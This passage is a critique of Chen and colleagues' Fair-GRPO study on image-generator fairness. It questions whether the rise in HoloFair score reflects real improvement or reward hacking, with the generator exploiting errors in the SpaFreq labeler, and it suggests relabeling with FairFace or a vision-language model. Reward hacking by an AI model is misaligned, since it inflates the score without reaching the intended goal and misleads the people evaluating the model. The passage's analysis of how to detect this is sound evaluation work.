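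Chen and colleagues checked for reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving the goal behind it. They concluded that they had avoided it because the HoloFair score rose along with the reward. But both numbers depend on SpaFreq's labels, so they would rise together even if the generator were exploiting SpaFreq's mistakes. The test prompts differed from the training prompts, which shows that the effect carries over to new wording, but not whether it would hold with another labeler. Measures of image quality stayed about the same, so the gain probably didn't come from badly drawn faces, but a realistic face near the boundary between two categories could still pass that check.

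Onoda and colleagues' comparison offers some indirect evidence for Fair-GRPO. It includes a training method that favors rarer groups, following Fair-GRPO's design but with CLIP in place of SpaFreq. This method raised the race score by 0.06 when CLIP labeled the images, 0.10 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.07 with FairFace, so this kind of reward can produce gains that also appear with other labelers. Those gains are modest, though, and they don't show how much of Fair-GRPO's rise from 0.521 to 0.677 would remain with another labeler. Chen and colleagues could check this without new training by having FairFace or a vision-language model label the pictures they have already generated.
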